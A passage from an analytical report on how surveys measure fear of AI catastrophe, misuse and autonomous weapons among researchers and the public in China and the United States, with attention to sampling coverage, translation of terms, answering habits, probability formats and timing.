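The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes reading thousands of replies and sorting them into about 50 categories, assigning each reply up to three. Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of replies, but "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate categories. Together, the three categories could cover up to 8.4% of replies, more than the share that mentioned jobs. Some of the replies about alignment concerned ordinary decisions, so the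 share worried about catastrophe is probably lower. Merging categories would also raise the totals for other worries, since nearly a quarter of replies mentioned some form of misuse or overuse.

Karanam acknowledges that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", but her answer to the question in her title, "Our survey suggests not", still goes further than the evidence. The survey shows that extinction is rarely researchers' greatest worry, but it did not measure how many of them worry about it at all.

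The London survey had a lower response rate than AI Impacts', at 7.6% compared with about 18% if both count everyone who started. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 researchers with papers on a preprint server, and their analysis includes 4,260 of them, or 4.3%. They did not pay respondents. They also recruited people who only apply AI or study it as social scientists, so their sample covers a wider range of fields.

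This survey did ask where people work, so it may be more useful for comparing the two countries. Of the 3,765 people who answered, 25% worked in the United States and 8% in China, or about 940 and 300 people. If researchers in China named existential risk as often as everyone else, only about 10 of them did, which is too few to show whether they are more or less worried than researchers in the United States. The survey was also available only in English, which may have put off some of the researchers in China whose opinions are hardest to learn from abroad.

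AI Impacts asked about the probability of extinction, and O'Donovan and colleagues asked about country of work. Together, these questions cover most of what a comparison of the two countries would need. Nobody seems to have published a survey that asks both questions of a large group of researchers in China.

### How much depends on the speed of progress

Other groups of experts have given estimates from well under 1% to around 50%. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues summarize, AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The sample of AI experts was small, and the 95% interval for their median ran from about 0.5% to 10%.

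The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly questions the same experts to track how their views change. In its June 2026 forecasts, the chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The panelists include computer scientists, economists, AI company employees and policy researchers. The institute chose them for their expertise, not as a sample of any country's experts, so these figures can't show whether specialists in China and the United States agree.

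The panel's forecasts suggest that two groups could give different overall risks just because they expect AI to progress at different speeds. Suppose both groups accept the panel's figures of 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, ignoring anything in between. A group that gives rapid progress a 20% chance would put the overall risk at 3.6%, while one that gives it an 80% chance would put it at 8.4%. This may partly explain why researchers who studied in Asia, and who expected advanced AI sooner, gave higher answers about extinction. A survey comparing American and Chinese experts should therefore ask how soon they expect powerful AI, so that a disagreement about the technology isn't mistaken for one about danger.

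Expert estimates depend as much on the definition of catastrophe as on the speed of progress. Saeri and colleagues found that experts gave 18 of 24 risks from AI a greater than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if nothing changes. The study also counted very large financial losses as catastrophic, so these estimates don't imply a high chance of extinction and can't be compared directly with a 5% chance of extinction over all time. With practical safeguards, the experts still put five risks above 10%, including environmental harm, unemployment, weapons and cyberattacks.

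### What Chinese experts have said

Without a representative survey, the evidence on experts in China is mainly statements by individuals, some of them strong. The experts who agreed on five red lines in Beijing in March 2024 included prominent Chinese scientists. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science the same year, warns that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. Hinton and others wrote it with three professors at Tsinghua University, the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang and the policy scholar Xue Lan. In 2021, Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, co-wrote a paper on technical defenses against the dangers of artificial general intelligence.

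These statements show that some of China's most senior AI scientists, and not only Western ones, fear losing control of AI. They don't show how common this fear is among Chinese researchers, because a list of signatures leaves out the people who would have refused to sign. Even if only 1% of a profession of 50,000 people were worried, there would be 500 possible signatories.

The organizers of a meeting on catastrophic risk also invite people who take the subject seriously, and those who find it silly have little reason to go. This can skew the results greatly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that when the audience at the Harvard talk in March 2026 was asked a slightly reworded version of AI Impacts' extinction question, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The median among AI researchers was 5%. The audience's answers don't represent opinion at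 Harvard, let alone in the United States.

Signatures are also weak evidence of how afraid the signatories are. People who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both support a ban on AI that copies itself without permission. A scientist concerned only about terrorists could sign the Beijing statement because it covers weapons and cyberattacks. The Science article lists three Tsinghua researchers among its authors, and the center behind the best Chinese public surveys is also at Tsinghua, so people abroad may hear the university's views more often than those of engineers at Chinese AI companies.

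Well-known scientists can have more influence than typical researchers because officials are more likely to listen to them. Their statements are better evidence of the advice Chinese leaders may be hearing than of what most researchers believe. An agreement to stop at a danger point would need both leaders and researchers to take the danger seriously, since engineers who thought it imaginary might not report that their system had reached that point.

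A survey of those engineers' beliefs would cost a modest sum. About 385 replies from a random sample of researchers working in China would be enough to estimate the share who put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points. At the 15% response rate of AI Impacts' survey, that would take roughly 2,600 invitations. The organizers would need to select people by where they work, offer the questions in Chinese as well as English, and ask researchers in the United States the same questions in the same month.

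## Concern about AI weapons and AI-assisted attacks

Surveys about AI and weapons cover both the fear that criminals or terrorists will use AI to build weapons or carry out attacks and the fear that states will use AI in war. An American might fear that a cult will use AI to engineer a virus and still want the US Army to have the best AI drones available.

Most AI researchers are seriously concerned about misuse by dangerous groups, but there is little evidence on what the Chinese public thinks of this risk. There is better evidence on autonomous weapons, because the polling company Ipsos asked people in both countries nearly the same question three times between 2017 and 2020. Opposition to these weapons was higher in the United States in 2017, higher in China in 2018, and about equal in 2020. Two other studies found more support for military AI in China than in the United States.

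### How one question can hide two fears

Suppose 40% of people in Northland fear terrorists with AI and another 10% fear only armies with AI. In Southland, 40% fear armies with AI and another 10% fear only terrorists with AI. A pollster who asked "Are you worried about AI weapons?" would get 50% in both countries and might report that they share a fear. But people in Northland would mostly want to stop chatbots from explaining how to grow a virus, while people in Southland would mostly want limits on drones.

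The main Chinese question on AI and weapons comes from a 2025 survey by CISS, the Tsinghua University center, which asked mainland adults how threatening the "application of artificial intelligence technology in nuclear, chemical and biological fields" was to China. About a third called the threat high or very high, compared with about 29% for uncontrolled AI. The published percentages for each item add up to about 103, so the true shares may be slightly lower. By average score, AI in these fields ranked seventh of 17 threats, and uncontrolled AI ranked 13th.

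The question doesn't specify who would be using the AI, so respondents could have pictured a terrorist cell, the American military or a careless laboratory. The other scores suggest that many were thinking of states, because terrorism had the lowest average score of the 17 threats and strategic competition with the United States had the highest. If so, the item is poor evidence of how much people in China fear terrorists with AI.

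CISS also reports that concern about AI in nuclear applications rose notably from the year before, but the change in wording since 2024 could explain some or all of the rise.

### What experts expect from misuse

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey (Grace et al.), 1,345 of the participating AI researchers rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. Of these, 73% thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted about AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. The same share thought so about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Only false information and the manipulation of public opinion (79%) were rated this way by more researchers.

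As Grace and colleagues point out, some researchers may have thought the scenario likely, while others may have thought only that it would be disastrous if it happened. The 73% also covers researchers from all countries, so it can't show whether those in China and the United States agree.

Forecasts avoid some of this ambiguity because they attach a probability to a defined event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026, the median expert on its panel saw a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public.

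Both experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035, and a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. An expert who held all of these median views would put the chance of a major harm event by 2031 at roughly 15%.

These numbers are much higher than the estimates for extinction, mainly because the threshold is much lower (a single plane crash can kill 50 people). They also cover far more than weapons. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next. Deliberate weaponization of AI by people ranked lower, alongside transportation accidents.

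That ranking suggests that the panel considered an engineered virus less likely than a software failure to cause the next major harm. The researchers in the 2023 survey could agree and still be extremely concerned about the virus, because it could kill far more people. The ranking doesn't show how much the panel feared terrorists compared with armies, since either could be behind a cyberattack.

### Public fear of misuse

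Most Americans in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm than about autonomous AI agents, but "harm" is broad, and many may have been thinking of fraud. The Federal Bureau of Investigation recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's median expert expects losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Many panelists cited deepfakes and personalized messages as reasons for the growth. Fear of AI-assisted scams is reasonable, but it is weak evidence of how people see biological weapons.

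For *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed a very small sample of 60 people from China and 52 from Germany. Participants read short statements about what AI might do within 10 years and rated how likely each was, how risky it would be for them personally if it happened, how useful it would be, and how they felt about it overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100% to +100%. Every Chinese participant who rated the statement that criminals would misuse AI gave it the highest possible risk score, while the German average was 40%.

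However, "every Chinese participant" means about a dozen people, or perhaps closer to 10 after skipped answers, because each person rated a random 15 of the 71 statements. If 74% of Chinese adults would give the top score, all 10 people in a random sample would give it about one time in 20. So even if the participants had been a random sample, the result would show only that a large majority of people in China probably see criminal misuse as very risky.

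The sample was far from random because the researchers recruited through their personal networks. A Chinese graduate student sent the survey to friends, colleagues and family, and people who know one another may well think alike. The study also produced 568 averages (71 statements, four ratings, two countries), so a few unanimous answers from such small groups are unsurprising. For example, all the Germans who rated the statement that AI "knows my secrets" gave it the lowest possible overall score.

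The same study suggests that people can feel differently about AI use by criminals and by armies. The German participants saw more risk than the Chinese participants in the statement that AI "determines warfare" (71% to 37%), whereas the Chinese participants saw more risk from criminals. The Chinese participants also saw some benefit in AI determining warfare, with an average of +22%, while the German average was −19%. Averaging each country's risk scores for criminals and warfare would hide the reversal, giving 69% for China and 56% for Germany. Brauner and colleagues urge caution about scores for individual statements, so the reversal is only an illustration. A comparison with Germany also cannot show how Chinese and American opinions differ.

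### Autonomous weapons

Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose...* (2019) reports a poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants to ban autonomous weapons. Ipsos told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons "capable of independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention", then asked how they felt about the use of these weapons in war. The online poll included about 1,000 people each in the United States and China.

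Human Rights Watch (2019), which coordinated the campaign, compared the results with a similar poll from January 2017. Human Rights Watch (2021) reports a third round from late 2020. The table shows the share opposed in each round. The 2017 figures come from subtracting the changes Human Rights Watch reported.

| Date | Opposed in China | Opposed in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 36% | 45% |
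| November–December 2018 | 60% | 52% |
| November–December 2020 | 53% | 55% |

Depending on the poll, Americans were more opposed, Chinese people were more opposed, or the two publics agreed. Opposition in China rose by 24 points in under two years, the largest increase in any country, and then fell by 7. Opinion may really be that unstable, since few people had thought about these weapons. But the 2017 question was slightly different, according to Human Rights Watch, and the people on Ipsos's Chinese panel may have changed.

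The change in the ages surveyed probably does not explain the fall in opposition in China after 2018. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) shows that opposition rises steadily with age across the countries surveyed, and the survey's upper age limit rose from 64 to 74 between the two rounds. If opposition also rises with age in China, including more older people should have raised measured opposition there.

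The 2018 gap also depends on whether people with no opinion are counted. In China, 60% were opposed, 32% were in favor and 8% were unsure. In the United States, 52% were opposed, 24% were in favor and 24% were unsure. Among people who took a side, 65% in China and 68% in the United States were opposed, so the 8-point Chinese lead becomes a 3-point American one. Similar shares of opponents, 67% in China and 70% in the United States, thought these weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill.

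The 2020 results probably aren't precise enough to show that the two countries were within 5 points of each other, although they look like the best evidence in any of these surveys that a fear is equally common in both. If the samples were random and weighting reduced precision as much as in 2018, the 90% interval for the 2-point gap would run from about −2 to 6 or 7 points. Ipsos also treats its American sample as representative of adults under 75, but warns that its Chinese respondents were more urban, more educated or better off than the population.

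A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva (2016) describes another weakness of questions like this one. Someone who opposes all weapons will also oppose autonomous ones, so the answers mix opinions about autonomy with opinions about weapons. To separate them, a pollster has to vary how much the machine decides while keeping the rest of the question similar.

For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), Ipsos asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China and the United States, how appropriate six military uses of AI were, on a scale from 1 to 7. The survey took place in January 2026. Three uses were not lethal, such as recommending safe evacuation routes, and three were lethal, such as identifying targets for air strikes. In the most extreme use, a defense system run by AI finds and destroys enemy units with no human involved.

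That system had the least support in all nine countries, so people in both China and the United States seem uncomfortable with machines that kill on their own. However, its average score fell below the neutral 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. Support across the six uses was higher in China and Taiwan than elsewhere, and the difference between lethal and non-lethal uses was smaller there.

This doesn't mean that opinion has swung toward autonomous weapons since 2020, because the two questions were different. The older one mentioned moral implications and asked about use in war by anyone. The newer one described a defense system that attacks "enemy units", which encourages respondents to picture their own side using it. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more principled opposition.

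They also found that only about 5% of the variation in support lay between countries. Two randomly chosen Americans would usually differ by much more than the American and Chinese averages do. A small gap between national averages is therefore a poor guide to how much two particular people, such as negotiators, would agree.

*Mind over Metal*, by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and two colleagues, describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in which support for autonomous weapons was again highest in China. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, the researchers varied what people read about the risk of hitting the wrong targets, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. People in all four countries responded similarly to the risk information. Changing the enemy had no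 significant effect, though this doesn't prove that the type of enemy is irrelevant.

### When a rival has the weapons

Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed the development of AI-enabled weapons for military conflicts and 39% supported it. Respondents were more willing to accept these weapons when the question supposed that another country was already developing them. Some of the 48% counted as opponents therefore seem to fear being without such weapons more than they fear the weapons themselves.

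The results of Jungherr and colleagues fit this pattern. People who saw more danger in AI, including a threat to humanity's existence, were slightly more supportive of its military use when other attitudes were held constant, although the researchers had expected them to be less supportive. Support was much more strongly associated with seeing benefits in AI and with a general willingness to use military force. For the fully autonomous system, perceived danger went with support about as strongly as moral objections to such weapons went with opposition.

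One explanation from Jungherr and colleagues is that people who consider AI powerful and dangerous expect rivals to use it, and conclude that their own side can't do without it. Another is that people who think AI is important rate both its risks and its benefits highly. A tendency to rate everything highly would produce the same result. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't separate these explanations.

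It is unclear whether fear of the United States has this effect in China. Jungherr and colleagues found that trust in a major power was linked to support for military AI in six countries, but China was not among them. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, for example, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive. The Prague experiment varied the enemy but not the enemy's weapons, so it can't be used to settle the question either.

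Chinese respondents see the United States as their main danger. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025) and the Carter Center surveyed Chinese opinion on foreign affairs. *Chinese public is divided over whether to seek global dominance* (Broomby, 2025) reports that the threats respondents most often called major were conflict with the United States over Taiwan (57%) and American economic competition (55%). The article doesn't mention AI. If the survey listed AI as a possible threat, at most 55% called it major.

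A survey experiment could test whether Americans and Chinese react alike to a rival's AI weapons. Pollsters would ask a random half of each country's sample whether their own army should develop weapons that choose their own targets. They would ask the other half the same question after telling them that the rival country already had such weapons. Another question, about terrorists using AI, would show how many people fear AI in the hands of terrorists but want it for their own soldiers.

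## Samples, translation and habits of answering

Ipsos asked people in China and the United States almost the same question about autonomous weapons, but their answers could differ for reasons other than opinion. Statistical adjustment can partly correct for some of these, such as groups missing from the sample. Translation problems are harder to correct, and nobody seems to have tested how well the standard questions about AI catastrophe work in Chinese.

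### Who the Chinese samples leave out

Ipsos's Chinese respondents are more urban, more educated or better off than the population, so villagers, older people with little schooling and poor migrant workers are probably scarce among them. Ipsos can draw a better sample in the United States. For Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), Ipsos surveyed 2,015 adults in October from a panel that it recruits, as Pew does, by sampling home addresses.

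How far could the missing people change a Chinese result? Suppose a survey's method can reach a share *c* of all adults, and a share *p* of those people hold some view. If *q* is the share among people out of reach, the national figure is

*c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × *q*

Nobody knows *q*, but it lies between 0 and 1, so the national figure lies between *c* × *p* and *c* × *p* + (1 − *c*).

In an Ipsos survey, 85% of Chinese respondents said that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. If the survey could reach only 60% of adults, a little less than the share of Chinese people who live in cities, and everyone it missed disagreed, the national figure would still be 51% (0.60 × 85%). Fewer than 45% of American respondents agreed with the statement. Missing rural respondents alone could erase this gap only if the Chinese survey reached fewer than about 53% of adults. Even if Ipsos also missed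 5% of Americans and all of them agreed, the American figure would rise only to about 48%.

In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 45% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. If a Chinese poll asked the same question and found 40%, the gap would be too small to pass the same test.

| Share of Chinese adults the survey could reach | National figure if 85% of respondents are optimistic | National figure if 40% of respondents fear extinction |
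|---|---|---|
| 60% | 51–91% | 24–64% |
| 80% | 68–88% | 32–52% |
| 92% | 78–86% | 37–45% |
| 98% | 83–85% | 39–41% |

With coverage of 60%, people in China could be far less or far more afraid than Americans. The range of possible national figures is always 1 − *c* wide, so the direction of the 5-point gap is certain only if the survey can reach about 92% of adults. If both polls found 45%, the Chinese one would need coverage of about 91% to guarantee that the national figures were within 5 points of each other, even before allowing for sampling error. The students at two Beijing universities are such a small share of Chinese adults that their answers alone would allow a national figure anywhere from 0% to 100%.

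These bounds assume that *p* is right for everyone within reach, which is generous for an opt-in panel. The results leave out city dwellers with smartphones who would never join a survey panel, just as they leave out farmers without smartphones. If only 20% of Chinese adults would ever join, the lower bound on optimism would be 17%, and the bounds would be too wide to be useful. American opt-in panels have the same weakness. People who refuse to join panels seem unlikely to hold opposite opinions to those who do join, but the bounds allow for that possibility.

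Age differences between samples can also make two countries seem to disagree when people of the same age hold the same views. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) compares people in four countries, including 246 Americans with a mean age of 42.0 and 205 Chinese participants with a mean age of 32.5. About 30% of the Americans were under 35, compared with 67% of the Chinese participants. If 30% of people under 35 in both countries feared losing control of AI, along with 20% of those aged 35 to 49 and 10% of those over 49, the study would have found this fear in 20% of the Americans and 26% of the Chinese participants.

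Pollsters can correct for an unbalanced sample by weighting, but only if it includes enough people from each group. The Chinese sample had 23 people aged 50 or over, who would have to represent all of China's older adults.

### What gets lost in translation

Chinese has one common word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, so the usual phrase for "AI safety" can also suggest hackers, leaked data or the protection of the state. A woman in Wuhan who says that AI *anquan* worries her may be thinking of someone stealing her face scan. The English phrase makes that reading a little less likely, but doesn't rule it out. A pollster who wants to know whether people fear that machines will escape human control has to describe that event instead of using the label.

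The usual term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), has a similar problem. People use it for a skidding car, a crowd or rising prices, and it doesn't specify who has lost control or whether they could get it back. In the Yahoo News poll, Americans judged whether AI would become too advanced for humans to control. A Chinese respondent asked whether AI might *shikong* could reasonably agree after reading about one delivery robot that crashed, so the Chinese question could get more agreement than the American one from people with the same beliefs.

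Translators also have to choose between meanings that an English word leaves open. "Concerned" in YouGov's question about extinction can become *danxin* (担心), to worry, or *guanzhu* (关注), to pay attention to something. People who follow AI news closely but don't worry about it would answer the two versions differently.

Corvino and Li used the term "frontier AI" instead of "transformative AI", which changed what their survey measured. Transformative AI means a system that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did, whereas frontier AI means the most advanced systems at the moment. A student who read about frontier AI in April 2024 could picture a chatbot she had used that morning. The familiar term was probably the better choice, since respondents would have had to guess what an unfamiliar one meant, but their answers are weak evidence of what they think about a technology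 that does not yet exist.

The standard safeguard is to translate the questions back into English, as Gillespie and colleagues did. This catches obvious mistakes, but it would probably miss the problem with *anquan*, because the second translator would see a questionnaire about AI and write "AI safety", matching the original.

In late 2025 Gallup interviewed 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom to test questions about AI for a survey of more than 140 countries. Lau and Nugroho report in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that participants mostly took "AI" to mean chatbots, and that some South Africans used "ChatGPT" to mean AI in general. An abstract definition of AI, about computers doing things that usually require human thinking, confused people more than it helped. Gallup replaced it with a list of common uses and the names of specific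 tools, which vary by country.

Naming popular chatbots as examples, with different ones in each country, suits a survey about using AI but would be awkward in one about catastrophe. A familiar chatbot makes the question easy to understand but also makes extinction seem absurd. Using different examples in each country could bring to mind companies with different reputations. A survey on loss of control would need its own interviews, in both Chinese and English, to find out what people imagine when a pollster mentions a system that nobody can switch off.

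Gallup also dropped a question about whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried about the future, because many felt both. One Indian participant described herself as 70% hopeful and 30% worried. A South African man felt proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's 15th employee, but also feared that AI would kill people because it knew their weaknesses. If he had been forced to choose and had picked "hopeful", the survey would have missed his fear. Gallup now asks about each feeling separately.

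Intelligence officers interpret words for probability differently even within one language, and interpretations also vary between countries. A study described in *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* found that German accountants assigned significantly lower values than American accountants did to the probability expressions in international accounting standards. Later researchers suggested that German accountants were more conservative and more averse to risk. If accountants in two rich Western countries interpret phrases in official standards differently, Chinese and American adults probably also differ in what they mean when they tell a poll that extinction is "somewhat likely". Nobody seems to have measured the direction of that difference.

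### Can statistics show that a question works in both countries?

Researchers often check whether the same person gives similar answers to the different items on a scale. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, the four items on attitudes to AI passed this test. But passing doesn't show that the scale means the same thing everywhere. Respondents in China could answer four questions about *anquan* very consistently even if the questions were measuring worry about data theft.

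A better test is whether the answers correlate with the same other opinions in each country. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analyzed provisional answers from 40,960 people in 24 national samples to a question about whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Optimism about science and technology was among the leading predictors of a favorable answer in every sample, which is fairly good evidence that people everywhere understood the question as at least partly about scientific progress.

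Other predictors were much less consistent. Secular reasoning was associated with a more favorable view of AI in one group of people with similar values, and perhaps with a less favorable view in another. In the most religious and traditional group of countries, people rated AI most favorably without being especially optimistic about science. Either people in different places understand the question differently, or they understand it the same way but form their opinions differently. Flanders and Nungsari acknowledge that their checks don't establish that the question works equally well in every language.

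Jungherr and colleagues found a link between seeing danger in AI and supporting its military use. Perhaps this odd correlation arose because some respondents treat "risky" as a synonym for "powerful". If so, a high risk score would be a poor measure of fear, and a country where this habit was more common would look more afraid than it is.

Researchers could test the translation directly by recruiting several hundred people fluent in both languages and randomly giving half the Chinese questionnaire and half the English one. Random assignment would make the groups otherwise similar, so any large difference in their answers would come from the language. Bilingual people are unusual, and some give more Chinese or more American answers depending on the language they are speaking, but the test would at least expose the worst wording.

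### Middle answers, extreme answers and agreement

People also differ in how they use an answer scale. In *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales Among East Asian and North American Students* (1995), Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson compared high school students in Taiwan, Japan, Canada and the United States. The Taiwanese and Japanese students chose the midpoint of seven-point scales more often than the North Americans, and the Americans chose the extremes more often than anyone else. These habits had little effect on how the countries' average answers compared. The Taiwanese students were teenagers 30 years ago, so the result is only a rough guide to adults in mainland China today.

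A small difference in answering habits can matter when the gap in opinion is also small. Suppose 45% of adults in each country are concerned about extinction, but 10% of Americans and 25% of Chinese respondents choose the middle option whatever they think. The pollster would find about 41% concerned in the United States and 34% in China. Leaving out the middle option would solve this, but it would force people who have no opinion to pick a side.

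Avoiding extreme answers is less of a problem if researchers add the top answers together, because someone reluctant to say "very concerned" will still be counted as "somewhat concerned". But comparing only the very concerned could make Americans look more frightened than they are.

The tendency to agree with any statement is the most worrying habit for the Chinese data, because Edelman's Chinese respondents agreed readily with complaints about AI as well as praise for it. If a share *a* of respondents agree with everything, and the rest answer honestly, the true figure behind an observed share *p* is

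(*p* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

If automatic agreement explained the whole gap in optimism, with 45% truly optimistic in both countries, 73% of Chinese respondents would have to agree with any statement. That is hard to believe, because about 64% of the Beijing students disagreed that AI could threaten the human race, so at most 36% of them can have agreed automatically. If that maximum applied to Ipsos's respondents, about 77% would still be truly optimistic. Adults with less education may agree automatically more often than elite students do, but they would have to do so at about twice the students' maximum rate to explain the whole gap.

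The same habit distorts the evidence on fear much more. If 30% of Chinese respondents agreed with every statement, excluding them would lower Ipsos's 85% to 79%, but it would lower the 63% of respondents to The Paper's poll who agreed that AI might lead to loss of control to 47%. The closer a figure is to 100%, the less automatic agreement can have inflated it. Pollsters can measure the habit by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement, for example that people will always be able to control AI. If the shares agreeing with the two statements add up to more than 100%, some people would agree with both.

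### Anchoring vignettes

Researchers can also measure how people use a scale with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented people. Every respondent rates these people on the same scale as themselves. If respondents in two countries give the same invented person different scores, they are using the scale differently, and researchers can correct for it.

Suppose a pollster describes Ann, who thinks about AI disasters roughly once a year, and Beth, who loses sleep over them every month. Respondents rate how worried each woman is, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), and then rate their own worry.

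| Person rated | Score from an American | Score from a Chinese respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 1 |
| Beth | 4 | 3 |
| The respondent | 4 | 3 |

Both respondents consider themselves exactly as worried as Beth. The American's raw score is higher only because the Chinese respondent scores everyone a point lower. Researchers would therefore compare the share of people in each country who are at least as worried as Beth, rather than average scores.

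Differences in how people use a rating scale can reverse a comparison between countries. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), Gary King, Christopher Murray and two colleagues found that people in China rated their own say in government higher than people in Mexico did, even though Mexico had competitive national elections. The order reversed when the researchers compared each person's answer with their ratings of invented characters who had more or less influence.

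The method assumes that respondents in both countries picture Beth the same way and judge her by the standard they apply to themselves. The second assumption would fail if some people in China would call an invented woman frightened but wouldn't admit to the same fear, and vignettes can't correct for dishonest answers. Vignettes also take up interview time and need translating. But descriptions of sleep and of how often someone thinks about a disaster are much easier to translate than "concerned", so two or three vignettes would probably be worth including in any survey that compares fear of AI across the two countries.

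### Percentages or "1 in X"

Asking for numbers avoids the ambiguity of "likely", but the format of the number greatly affects the answers. As part of its 2022 study of existential risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates about the chance of human extinction by 2100. When asked for percentages, they gave median answers of 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI, close to the 6% and 3% the institute got from experts.

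The researchers then surveyed the graduates again in a different format. They listed ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Median estimate by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
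| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times lower |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times lower |

The same people therefore gave AI a 1 in 50 chance of killing everyone and also rated this as less likely than a random baby becoming president. Most of them presumably had no number in mind. People filling in a blank percentage tend to write whole numbers, and 1% already sounds low, whereas one in a million seems like an ordinary answer on a list that includes lightning.

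The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which had more effect. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see a "1 in 20" chance as riskier than a 5% chance, so someone expressing the same level of fear in the "1 in X" format would give a somewhat lower probability. The institute's result went in that direction, but the format alone could hardly account for a factor of 600,000, so the examples probably explain much of the difference.

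Although the estimates fell sharply, the median for AI changed only from 40% of the median for all causes in the first format to 50% in the second. This ratio is a crude measure, but it suggests that people are surer which dangers are bigger than how big any of them is. Researchers surveying both countries might learn more by asking whether AI is more or less likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, and by how much, than by asking for the probability of either.

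It is unclear how much AI researchers' estimates would change with a different answer format. AI Impacts asked for percentages, and researchers have probably thought more about the question than the graduates had. But even an effect a thousand times smaller than the one for AI in the table would turn the researchers' median of 5% into about 1 in 12,000. The format can't by itself explain why researchers who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10% and those who had studied in North America gave 5%, because all of AI Impacts' respondents used the same one. But it does make both numbers poor guides to the actual level of fear.

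The effect of the format could also depend on language. Chinese speakers count large numbers in units of ten thousand, and an everyday word for "just in case", *wanyi* (万一), literally means "one in ten thousand". A 1-in-10,000 chance might therefore feel more familiar in Chinese than in English, but it is unclear whether it would also feel more frightening. A careful pollster would show the same list of examples in both countries and give each answer in both forms, such as "0.1%, or 1 in 1,000". *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends using several formats.

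### Surveys taken months apart

Differences in timing can distort a comparison between two surveys even when the translation is perfect. In YouGov's series, American concern about extinction fell by 10 points between April 2023 and late 2024, then rose by 9 points by the spring of 2026, a change of about half a point a month in each direction. At that pace, two countries whose opinions were always identical would appear to differ by 5 points if pollsters surveyed them 10 months apart. The Tsinghua center's latest survey and The Argument's poll were roughly 10 months apart.

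Opinions on less familiar subjects can change faster. Chinese opposition to autonomous weapons rose by about one percentage point a month between Ipsos's first two polls, though the change in wording may have caused the rise.

The gap in general optimism has been much steadier. In 2022, Ipsos found that 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, a gap of 43 points. In 2025 the gap was still at least 40 points. Stanford HAI notes that the set of countries in the survey has changed over the years, so it is safer to follow trends in each country separately than to use Ipsos's worldwide averages.

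Dreksler and colleagues count the shortage of good tracking studies among the main gaps in research on public opinion about AI. Tracking is harder than usual here because AI keeps changing, so the same question asked in different years doesn't measure quite the same fear. Someone who told a pollster in early 2023 that AI frightened them may have been thinking of a chatbot that made things up, while someone who says so now may be thinking of agents that can break into a company's computers.

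Running both surveys in the same week would remove most, but not all, of this problem. A safety researcher's resignation from an American laboratory in September 2026 was presumably much bigger news in the United States than in China, and a poll taken that week would have measured Americans at an unusually anxious moment. Repeating the joint survey a few months later would show whether any gap between the countries outlasted the news.

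## Whether people in China tell pollsters what they think

People can understand a question and still give a pollster a safer answer than the one they believe. List experiments suggest that people in China overstate their support for the government by 4 to about 30 percentage points. Nobody seems to have tested whether they also hide their views on AI risk. If they did so as often as they hide doubts about the government, China would still be more optimistic about AI than the United States, but much of the gap in fear of extinction could disappear.

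### What pollsters can ask

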